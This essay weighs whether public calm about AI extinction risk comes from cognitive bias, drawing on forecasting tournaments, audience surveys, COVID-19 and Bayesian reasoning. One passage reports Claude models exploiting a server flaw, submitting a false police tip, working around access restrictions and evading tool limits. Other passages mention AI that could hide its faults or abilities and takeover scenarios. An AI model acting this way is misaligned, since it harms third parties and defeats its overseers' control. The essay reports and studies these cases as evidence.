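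The audience study by Kestin and Soares gives some evidence on this. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026, he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

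The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers record as a change from 50% to 70%. This overstates the effect, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of people did not change their answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
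|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most, as rational ignorance would predict. But before the talk, their estimates were no lower than those of people who knew the arguments well. If ignorance had been holding newcomers' estimates down, they should have started lower. Newcomers may instead have responded to a vivid, hour-long talk by a persuasive speaker, and a survey six months later could test whether the effect lasts.

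The audience was also far from typical, since people chose to attend an event about a book with that title. In a 2023 national poll that used the same statement about priority, 70% of voters agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 about 40% did. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the reported shift is too large. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, the people who stayed could easily guess which answers the speaker hoped for, and Soares was a co-author. It also did not measure whether anyone took action afterward.

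To separate ignorance from bias, researchers could pay a random sample of the public to study the strongest arguments on both sides for several weeks. Their views should settle near those of well-informed people if ignorance is the cause, but a gap should remain if it is bias. However, well-informed people disagree with one another, as the months of debate in the forecasting tournament showed.

Rational ignorance also matters for premise 5, the claim that weak public concern is no sign that the risk is small. If people are calm because they have sensibly never looked into the question, their calm is almost no evidence about the size of the risk. So even if ecological critics are right that nobody is being irrational, a sceptic could not cite public calm as evidence that the risk is small.

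### Disagreement among experts

People who cannot judge the technical arguments might reasonably look to those who can, and find that they disagree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was more than three times the median because a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

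Disagreement is a good reason to be unsure how large the risk is, but a poor reason to treat it as zero. Someone who trusts both groups in the tournament equally would average their figures and get about 1.7%. Yet many people seem to treat a dispute among experts as a reason to wait. An experiment could truthfully tell some people where experts agree and others where they differ. If doubt about the experts holds people back, those told about the agreement should become more willing to support costly measures. If the problem is numbing, they might raise their estimates of the risk without giving it more priority.

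### Competition between firms and states

The firms and governments that develop AI, rather than voters, have the most power over it. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If both race or both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each firm that races adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out both firms' profits and kill their owners. Each firm's owners value their lives at 200. The table gives one firm's expected payoff, which is its profit times the chance of no catastrophe, minus 200 times the chance of one.

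| | The other firm pauses | The other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| This firm pauses | 50 | −0.5 |
| This firm races | 75.5 | 25 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 25 each, although they could have had 50. The owners judged the risk correctly and cared about their own survival. States in an arms race can face the same problem.

Owners who do not believe in the danger would race too, so we cannot tell from the racing which explanation is right. Owners' attitudes to a common limit are more informative. Those who see the danger and feel trapped should want a rule that binds everybody, because it would raise their payoff from 25 to 50, whereas those who think the risk is zero expect 50 either way and have no reason to want one. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown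 so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump has resisted because China might gain an advantage. We would expect both positions under this model. But a company gives up little by calling for regulation, and established firms may hope that rules will keep out competitors. It would be much better evidence if a company accepted outside inspection that could stop its most profitable work.

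### Caring more about the near future

Many people give less weight to harms further in the future. If someone discounts the future by 5% a year, a harm in *t* years counts for 1/1.05ᵗ of the same harm today. That is 61% after ten years, 9% after 50 and less than 1% after 100. Such a person would rather save one life now than 100 lives a century from now. Philosophers dispute whether such discounting is a mistake, so the ecological critics' objection to disputed norms applies here.

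Discounting the future may explain much of the neglect of slow dangers, but it is a poor explanation for neglect of AI risk. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would still count as about 6% at this discount rate, which is far too much to ignore. Discounting can explain the public's lack of concern only if people expect the danger to arrive late, and polls on extinction rarely ask when people expect it. Researchers could test this by telling different groups that the same catastrophe is five, 20 or 80 years away. Concern should fall steadily with distance if people discount the future. If it is as low for a disaster five years away as for the later ones, impatience is not the reason, and an inability to picture the event becomes a better explanation.

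## Whether AI risk lies outside the environments where heuristics work

Research on causes of death suggests that people often judge a danger well from remembered examples and recent experience. This works only where the examples and experience are informative. *Rethinking Cognitive Biases* treats many biases as mismatches, in which a strategy that suits one environment gives poor results in a new one. Whether AI creates such a mismatch depends on the harm. A chatbot that invents a court case, a cyberattack that blacks out several countries and human extinction are all AI risks, but people would learn about them in very different ways.

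### Five conditions and three kinds of harm

Work on ecological rationality suggests five conditions that make such judgements trustworthy:

- Events repeat. People estimated odds well in experiments that let them watch hundreds of outcomes.
- Feedback is quick. People stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds in which the reversals cost them money.
- People survive their errors and can use what they have learned.
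- The environment is stable, so old examples still describe the present danger.
- The cues people use track the danger, as the number of deaths among a person's acquaintances tracks a disease's true toll.

No ecological critic has applied these conditions to AI as a set. The table gives rough answers for three kinds of harm.

| Condition | Present AI harms | A large but recoverable disaster | Extinction |
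|---|---|---|---|
| Events repeat | Yes, daily | Rarely | No |
| Feedback is quick | Often | Only once a disaster has happened | None from the event itself |
| People survive their errors | Nearly always | Most people do | No |
| The environment is stable | Partly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Cues track the danger | Often | Sometimes | Unknown |

The ordinary habit of learning from mistakes works for many of AI's present harms. Someone whose chatbot gets a recipe wrong finds out when they cook it, and after a few mistakes they know which answers to check. But a job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects may never learn why, so even a frequent harm can go unnoticed. Some familiar cues have also stopped working. A fluent, detailed answer from a person is a fair sign that they know the subject, but a chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

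Suppose an AI-run attack shuts down hospitals and power stations in several countries and kills 50,000 people. Before the attack, everyone is like the residents of a flood plain that has never flooded. Afterwards, people have a vivid example, and governments can investigate the cause and change the rules. People's habits would therefore not protect them from the first disaster, but would help them prevent a second if it resembled the first and came before they lost interest, as homeowners do with flood insurance. If AI systems had changed greatly in the meantime, people might be guarding against a kind of attack that nobody would attempt again.

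Extinction by definition cannot happen repeatedly, give people feedback to learn from or be survived, so it does not meet the conditions under which heuristics work. A defence of people's calm about it based on ecological rationality therefore has to rest on smaller incidents that happen repeatedly, come early enough and are a reliable guide to the larger danger. But the absence of these conditions does not show whether people's estimates of the risk are too high or too low.

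### Small failures as warnings

AI systems produce small failures that people can survive and study. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

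According to news reports, a Claude model sent a false tip through one of the forms, a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This is partly how ecological critics hope people learn, because the failures did little damage and led to a change. But the feedback was slow, and it reached the public only because the company looked for failures and published what it found.

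Such incidents are better evidence about a catastrophe if both have the same cause. Airlines learn from near misses because the same mistakes cause collisions. When a model works around a restriction to finish a task, it does on a small scale what people who fear a loss of control expect a more capable system to do on a large one, so these incidents are useful evidence. But a system that could hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it would give no such warnings, so a year without incidents would be consistent with both safety and that kind of danger.

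Small failures can also reassure people. Two readers of Anthropic's report may accurately remember the same examples, but one may conclude that AI systems break rules and the other that they break rules and nothing much happens.

Some researchers have tried to create faster feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". They propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method the 2022 forecasting tournament also used. Forecasters can be scored within days, but the score measures agreement. If two teams share a mistaken assumption, each will predict the other's answers well, and the feedback will reinforce the mistake.

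### The stable-world principle

Ecological critics would dispute that a heuristic needs a stable environment. According to what Gigerenzer (2023) calls the stable-world principle in *Psychological AI*, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. On this view, instability is a reason to prefer simple heuristics to complex algorithms.

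His main example is Google Flu Trends, which predicted how many people would visit a doctor with flu. To build it, Google's engineers tested 450 million algorithms on 50 million search terms. The winning algorithm associated flu with winter, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, it predicted too few visits for months. The engineers raised the number of variables from 45 to about 160, and the new version predicted too many visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer and his co-workers compared Google's system with a rule that predicts this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was 9%, and that of Google's system was 20%.

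*Embodied Heuristics* gives another example, the gaze heuristic, which works in the changing conditions of a hunt. A predator that moves to keep its prey at a constant angle of view can intercept it even if the prey changes direction.

Both rules work despite change because new information keeps arriving. The hunter can see its prey the whole time, and the flu rule uses a new figure every week. When forecasters had to predict flu three or four weeks ahead, the rule lost its advantage and a neural network did best. A simple rule can therefore work in an unstable environment if feedback arrives faster than the environment changes. Whether such rules work for AI risk depends on whether people's information keeps up with the technology.

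That was difficult in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of puzzle games that give an AI agent no rules and no stated goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When it came out in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

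Part of this rise came from better test conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it went along. Even so, the rise from less than 1% to 70% is large, and anyone who concluded in March that AI could not handle an unfamiliar game was wrong by the autumn. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 and found it unreliable is relying on a single data point, as the flu rule does, but theirs is two years old.

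These results are also some evidence against the stable-world principle, because Gigerenzer expected complex algorithms to struggle with ill-defined problems. Puzzle games are a limited test, since the real world is far less orderly. Forecasting is a stronger test because world events are a standard example of an unstable environment. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* reports that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans. The principle may describe the statistical models of the 2010s better than it describes the AI systems of 2026.

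### What the forecasters missed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lets us check the forecasts of people who work much harder than most to keep up. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

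| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise would prove little, because unlikely things happen. The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because the same improvement in language models lifted all the scores. The experts thought that surprise unlikely, and the superforecasters thought it very unlikely. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

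The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of assuming the future will resemble the present cannot explain both this overestimate and their underestimates of change in AI.

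Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. This limits how far ecological critics can use the result to support simple rules. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" has the same weakness as Gigerenzer's turkey, because it is right every time until the first catastrophe.

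Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Effort and knowledge therefore help with near-term questions. But accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk by 2100, so it does little to show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

### AI as a normal technology

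The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI is putting people in an unfamiliar situation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but a hospital adopting it has to test it, train staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise work around the new machines.

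If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI risk meets more of the five conditions than the table suggests. When people adopt AI gradually, mistakes show up in a few places first, while they are still small. Companies that cause accidents lose customers or face lawsuits, and other companies learn from those accidents. Many smaller disasters would probably come before any large one. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit its power without matching its intelligence. For example, a bank can require a human signature on large transfers however clever its software is.

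They would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb shocks and recover, than take drastic measures against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Ecological critics should find this appealing, because resilience does not depend on an accurate forecast.

The argument is persuasive for harms that come from products people have to buy and install, but weaker where a system can do harm before anyone adopts it. The incidents in Anthropic's report happened during tests and internal use, and the agencies whose websites Claude misused had not chosen to use it there. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the impact was minimal and that familiar institutions did their job, since Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. They could add that a model may master puzzle games years before a hospital uses it with patients.

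A serious disaster caused by a system that few organisations had adopted would count against their view, as would companies handing over control of dangerous equipment within months of a new model's release. Their view gives reasons to think that trial and error would stop a problem long before it threatened extinction, but it does not show that people could learn about extinction itself by trial and error.

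### Early COVID-19 as a test case

In early 2020, as the new danger of COVID-19 was starting to grow, two prominent writers on human judgement argued that people were too afraid of it. On 28 February, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, wrote in Bloomberg Opinion that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed probability neglect, the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. In the experiment he cited, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. At the end of March, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie objected that a study of 156 undergraduates imagining a shock had little to do with a pandemic (Ritchie 2020).

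Gigerenzer, from the opposite camp in the rationality wars, reached a similar diagnosis on 12 March in *Why what does not kill us makes us panic*. He attributed fear of the virus to people's dread of anything that kills many at once. In 2009 the British government predicted up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but fewer than 500 people died. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to an estimated 1,500 extra road deaths. Gigerenzer said at the outset that only hindsight would show whether people had overreacted or underreacted to COVID-19, but the past responses to new threats that he described were all overreactions.

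By the end of March, more than 10,000 people had died in Italy alone. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. On 26 March, Sunstein (2020) reversed his position in the Bloomberg column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, despite having long criticised the precautionary principle, which calls for costly precautions even when the science is uncertain. The column cited an estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million deaths over seven months, a benefit worth $17 trillion.

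Sunstein's first column was right that most people in Europe and North America had little chance of catching the virus at that moment, but the current risk was a poor cue to what was coming. As Route Fifty's *Cancel Everything* (2020) pointed out at the time, Italy had 62 known cases on 22 February, 888 on 29 February and 4,636 on 6 March. On 29 February, a rule that assumed no change would have predicted 888 cases for 6 March, which was about 3,700 too low. A rule that extended the past week's growth rate would have predicted about 8,700, which was about 4,100 too high. The errors are similar in size, but the low one was worse, because a hospital that prepared for too few patients would have had to turn people away, while one that prepared for too many would have had spare beds.

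Personal experience was an even slower guide. Suppose infections double every three days, and deaths occur three weeks after infection. By the time a town has its first death, infections have doubled seven times, so there are 128 times as many as when that person caught the virus. Someone who waits until an acquaintance dies before taking precautions will act far too late, although counting deaths among acquaintances works well for judging how common heart disease is.

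The frightened public was therefore closer to the truth than the experts who explained its fear, but one episode cannot show that dread is reliable, and the same fear had misled people about swine flu. A better argument against Sunstein appeared in UnHerd at the time. He had conceded that nobody could say how big the threat was, so he could not know that people were exaggerating it. It can also be rational to overreact to an uncertain danger that multiplies.

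Ritchie named Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore as countries that had contained COVID-19 better. All three had faced outbreaks of SARS or MERS, related diseases, in the previous two decades. This is what one would expect if a recoverable disaster helps people recognise the next one. An AI danger might also grow quickly while most people's own experience of AI stayed harmless. But anyone could plot daily COVID-19 cases, and there is no comparable count for AI.

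### Simple rules when nobody can calculate

In a later interview with BfR, Germany's institute for risk assessment, Gigerenzer criticised complex forecasts of the pandemic, such as those from Imperial College London in March 2020, for ignoring uncertainty and predicting too many deaths. This was partly unfair, because Imperial's highest figures assumed that nobody would take precautions, and people did. But his complaint about ignoring uncertainty also applies to forecasts of AI risk. If heuristics fail for extinction because it has no precedent and gives no feedback, anyone who calculates its probability has no precedent or feedback to use either. Suppose a forecaster multiplies six guesses together to get 3%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 64.

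Ecological critics often recommend simple rules in such situations. Economists at the Bank of England found that a plain leverage ratio, which gives every asset equal weight, predicted bank failures better than the standard formulas that weight assets by their risk. Gigerenzer also describes a parent deciding whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and 12 have fallen from trees. Yesterday, a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. The river still has fewer accidents on record, two against 12, but a sensible parent keeps the child out of the water because the river has probably changed.

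A comparable rule for AI might have a developer answer three questions, in order, before giving a system more freedom:

1. Could a failure do harm that nobody could reverse? If not, go ahead and learn from any mistakes.
2. Has this system, or one like it, recently done something serious that its developers cannot explain? If so, pause until they can.
3. Could people still shut the system down if it failed? If so, go ahead. If not, pause.

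Gigerenzer's group calls a sequence of questions like this a fast-and-frugal tree. Gigerenzer describes how the group worked with economists at the Bank of England on trees that predict bank failure. Under the tree proposed here, a recipe chatbot could go ahead after the first question. A system that helps design its own successor might not be cleared by that question, and an unexplained attempt to get around a restriction would then halt it.

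The rule might work even though it does not require an estimate of the probability of extinction. The pause after an unexplained incident illustrates why. Suppose such incidents occur with 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones, and that each pause costs $1 billion and lets engineers fix any danger. If developers build 1,000 systems and nearly all are harmless, false alarms will cost about $200 billion. The table shows how common dangerous systems must be for the pauses to be worth their cost.

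| Cost of one catastrophe | Pauses are worthwhile if dangerous systems are more common than |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | About 1 in 220 |
| $10,000 trillion | About 1 in 45 million |

Decisions about a recoverable disaster require a fairly good estimate of the danger, which people may be able to get from experience. If a catastrophe would be irreversible, people who put the danger at 1 in 100 should make the same choice as people who put it at 1 in a million, so they can act without settling their disagreement.

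This advantage also leads to the main objection, that such rules can forbid too much. If a chance of 1 in 45 million justifies a pause, almost any frightening story would justify one, and a cautious developer would never build anything. Requiring a real incident, like the crocodile attack, excludes imaginary dangers, but it also allows a system that hides its faults, unless the developers correctly judge that they could not shut it down.

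Sunstein has long argued more broadly that a rule against anything that might cause a disaster would also forbid doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Pausing an AI system might prevent it from helping to find a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, just as some of the Americans who drove to avoid flying died as a result. A workable rule has to limit the harm it causes, for instance by ending a pause after 90 days unless investigators have found a fault. But choosing 90 days instead of nine or 900 requires some judgement of how likely the danger is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

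## What a proven bias says about the size of the risk

If psychologists settled the disputes about premises 2 to 4 and proved that people's habits of judgement make them too calm about AI, someone who puts the chance that the risk is high at 10% would have to decide whether to change that figure. The answer would depend on where the 10% came from and whether they had already lowered it because other people seemed calm.

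### Calm as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. They also need two likelihoods, which are the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. From these they can work out the posterior, the probability they should give the claim afterwards. If *H* means that the risk is high and *U* means that the public is unconcerned, the rule is:

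*P(H | U) = P(H) × P(U | H) / [P(H) × P(U | H) + P(not H) × P(U | not H)]*

In this example, the prior probability that the risk is high is 10%. If people judged such risks well, they would probably notice a high one, so the chance that they are unconcerned might be 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, the risk is high in 100, and people are unconcerned in 20 of those. It is low in the other 900, and people are unconcerned in 720. People are therefore unconcerned in 740 worlds, and the risk is high in 20 of those, or 2.7%.

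If bias hides the danger, so that people are unconcerned in 75 of the 100 high-risk worlds instead of 20, then the risk is high in 75 of the 795 worlds with an unconcerned public, or 9.4%. Learning about the bias reverses nearly all of the drop from 10% to 2.7%, but it doesn't raise the estimate above 10%. The estimate would exceed 10% only if people were unconcerned *more* often when the risk is high than when it is low, for example because real danger drives them into denial. Even if they were unconcerned in 90% of high-risk worlds and 80% of low-risk worlds, the estimate would rise only to about 11%.

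In polls from 2026, most Americans express at least some concern about AI, which complicates the matter. The same calculation shows how strong their concern would be as evidence about the size of the risk.

| How people respond | Chance of unconcern if the risk is high | Chance of unconcern if it is low | Estimate if the public is unconcerned | Estimate if the public is concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
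| They judge well | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Bias hides a high risk | 0.75 | 0.80 | 9.4% | 12% |
| Bias calms them in either case | 0.75 | 0.95 | 8.1% | 36% |

In the second row, people react in nearly the same way whether or not there is a danger, so neither their worry nor their calm is much evidence about it. A campaigner who uses this kind of bias to dismiss public calm cannot then cite public worry as strong evidence of danger. In the third row, the bias makes false alarms rare, so concern is strong evidence when it appears. The experiments on availability and scope insensitivity do not show which row is closer to the truth for AI.

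### Explaining a belief without refuting it

As an example of debunking, the philosopher Jonathan Egeland gives Sigmund Freud's theory that belief in God comes from wishful thinking. Even if Freud was right about every believer, God might still exist. To conclude from the theory that God does not exist is to commit the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. The theory could at most take away a reason for believing.

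Sometimes explaining what caused a belief does not discredit it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, someone may be calm about AI because an engineer they trust explained why a particular danger was unlikely. To debunk their calm, a critic would have to show that the engineer's explanation was poor or had little to do with why they are calm.

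*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) sets out what such a critic needs to show. In an example Ballantyne borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the music, because parents tend to favour their children.

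Ballantyne then changes the story so that the father is a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism. Being a parent is no longer enough reason to call him biased. A critic therefore has to show that something tends to distort judgements of this kind, show that it applies to the person in question, and have looked properly for anything that offsets it. A machine-learning engineer who is calm about AI risk has no more experience of extinction than anyone else, but knowledge of how the systems work might make up for this.

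Ballantyne also rejects a tempting argument: I am right, so you are wrong, and since you are clever and well informed, you must be biased. His objection is that anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent. Campaigners who start from premise 1, the claim that people respond too little to the risk, can easily make the same argument. If their only evidence of bias is that people are calm about a danger the campaigners consider large, they have assumed what they needed to prove.

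### When a bias should change an estimate

Debunking only restores the starting estimate, except when people find a bias in their *own* estimate and know its direction and size. They should then correct for it.

AI forecasters have some of the information they would need to do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The real scores were far above what they had thought likely. A forecaster with that record knows her forecasts of progress have been too low and can measure by how much.

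Say she gives a 20% chance that AI able to run whole companies will exist by 2035, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe if it did exist. Her overall estimate is then 2%. If her record convinces her that the 20% should be 60%, her overall estimate rises to 6%. She can make this correction because past test scores showed how wrong she had been. She has no similar evidence about whether the 10% is too high or too low, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the use of track records for long-range questions as an open problem.

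Overconfidence can also justify a higher estimate. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert puts the odds against a disaster at a million to one, without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the true reliability is probably closer to 20 to 1, though he adds that this is not an exact conversion. For example, if the expert's argument has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance given such a mistake, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would instead have a 1 in 2 chance, the overall risk is about 1 in 20.

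Both results are far above one in a million, but they differ by a factor of 500, and we cannot determine which is right from research on overconfidence. For that, we would need to know how dangerous the technology is if the expert's argument fails. The same research gives a reason to lower the estimate of someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone.

Correcting for availability or scope insensitivity would be harder still. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who think people often fail to remove their own biases. People may not notice a bias, be unable to control it, misunderstand its effect, or not care enough to correct it. They can also overcorrect. For example, someone might raise their estimate from 5% to 50% because they think the lack of any precedent made it ten times too low, even though they had already allowed for that when they chose 5%.

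People are also quicker to see bias in others than in themselves. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interested bias to him than those who agreed did. Introspection does not help people much in finding their own biases, because a biased judgement feels the same as a sound one. He compares this to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Her calculations will seem fine to her either way, so she needs an oxygen meter rather than a second look at them.

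### Bias charges against people who worry

Sceptics can use the same form of argument against people who rate the risk from AI as high, for example by charging that they find detailed stories too convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

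A vivid account of an AI takeover might convince people in the same way. If the account has six steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole account has only a 26% chance of coming true.

Yudkowsky replies that extinction could happen in many ways, so it does not depend on any single story. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Reassuring stories, like frightening ones, can seem more likely than they are when they require several things to happen together. Five independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all work only 59% of the time.

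This reply is weaker if the routes to disaster share a step. If all of them require a system that humans cannot shut down, and the chance that anyone builds one is 20%, the total risk cannot exceed 20%, however many routes there are. People have to study AI to find out whether its risk is more like a chain of steps or a list of alternatives.

Another charge is that worried people are a self-selected group. Noosphere89 (2025), in the LessWrong forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes Philip Trammell's account of how this happens. In his example, 1,000 people start to hear a case in five rounds, and after each round 30% of the remaining listeners find it unconvincing and leave. Only 240 hear the whole case, and 168 of them accept it. These believers can truthfully say that most people who heard all the arguments agree with them, and that each person who left did so at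 a step most listeners accepted. Yet 832 of the original 1,000 were not convinced, and this could happen whether the conclusion was true or false.

This makes surveys of experts hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with graduate-level training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning, partly to find out how familiar they were with theoretical research on AI safety. If those who knew this research well were more worried, they might have learned something from it, or people who were already worried might have been more willing to read it.

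The user Raemon commented on the LessWrong post that reading the critics had made the case for AI risk more convincing over four years, because many of them did not seem to understand its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but still thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from a debate.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Forecasters who come to fear AI may leave to work on safety, so the remaining forecasters would be more sceptical. Engineers who think AI is too dangerous to build may take other jobs, so those still building it would be less worried. A correct argument can also gain followers because it is correct. A list of who believes what is therefore poor evidence for either side unless we know how the people came to be on it.

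A third charge is that members of a group reinforce one another's fears. Suppose an informed person is twice as likely to be worried if the risk is high as if it is low. Hearing that one such person is worried should then raise an estimated 10% probability that the risk is high to 18%. Hearing the same from ten people who formed their views independently should raise it above 99%. But if nine of them adopted the view of the tenth, it should rise only to 18%. Someone who attends a conference on AI risk and counts each worried person there as independent evidence will become far too sure that the risk is high.

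Most groups fall between these extremes, since people read the same essays but also think for themselves. Similarly, a million people who are calm because nobody around them looks alarmed, like the subjects in the room that filled with smoke, provide hardly more evidence than a few of them would.

### The tournament in which few people changed their minds

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides the best available data on these charges, because it brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. Karger and colleagues reported in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 that four months of discussion had not moved either side much towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute had offered money for persuading others, but it reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

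Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing weak clues about the distant future as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. This explanation fits the findings that strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and that they overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

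Short-term and long-term forecasts may also differ because forecasters expect the danger to come from systems much more powerful than those of 2022. Someone who thinks this should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, just as a climate scientist might predict little change in sea level by next summer and a great deal by the end of the century. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could ask proponents what they expect to see in the meantime, such as AI systems that hide their abilities from testers, and check whether it happens.

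The proponents overestimated other people's forecasts, which is more awkward for them because this mistake is easy to verify. It suggests they misjudged how widely others shared their fears, as people might if they mostly talk to those who agree with them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. But this does not show the lower estimates were more accurate. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, those with typical views will predict the group well whether or not the group is right.

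Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. General pessimism could explain this, but the risks might be connected, for instance if AI helps people make biological weapons. If temperament is the cause, it would also explain why other participants gave low estimates for all of these risks.

None of this shows that only the worried side is biased. The sceptics changed their minds no more than the experts did, and confirmation bias would explain both groups' stubbornness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions.

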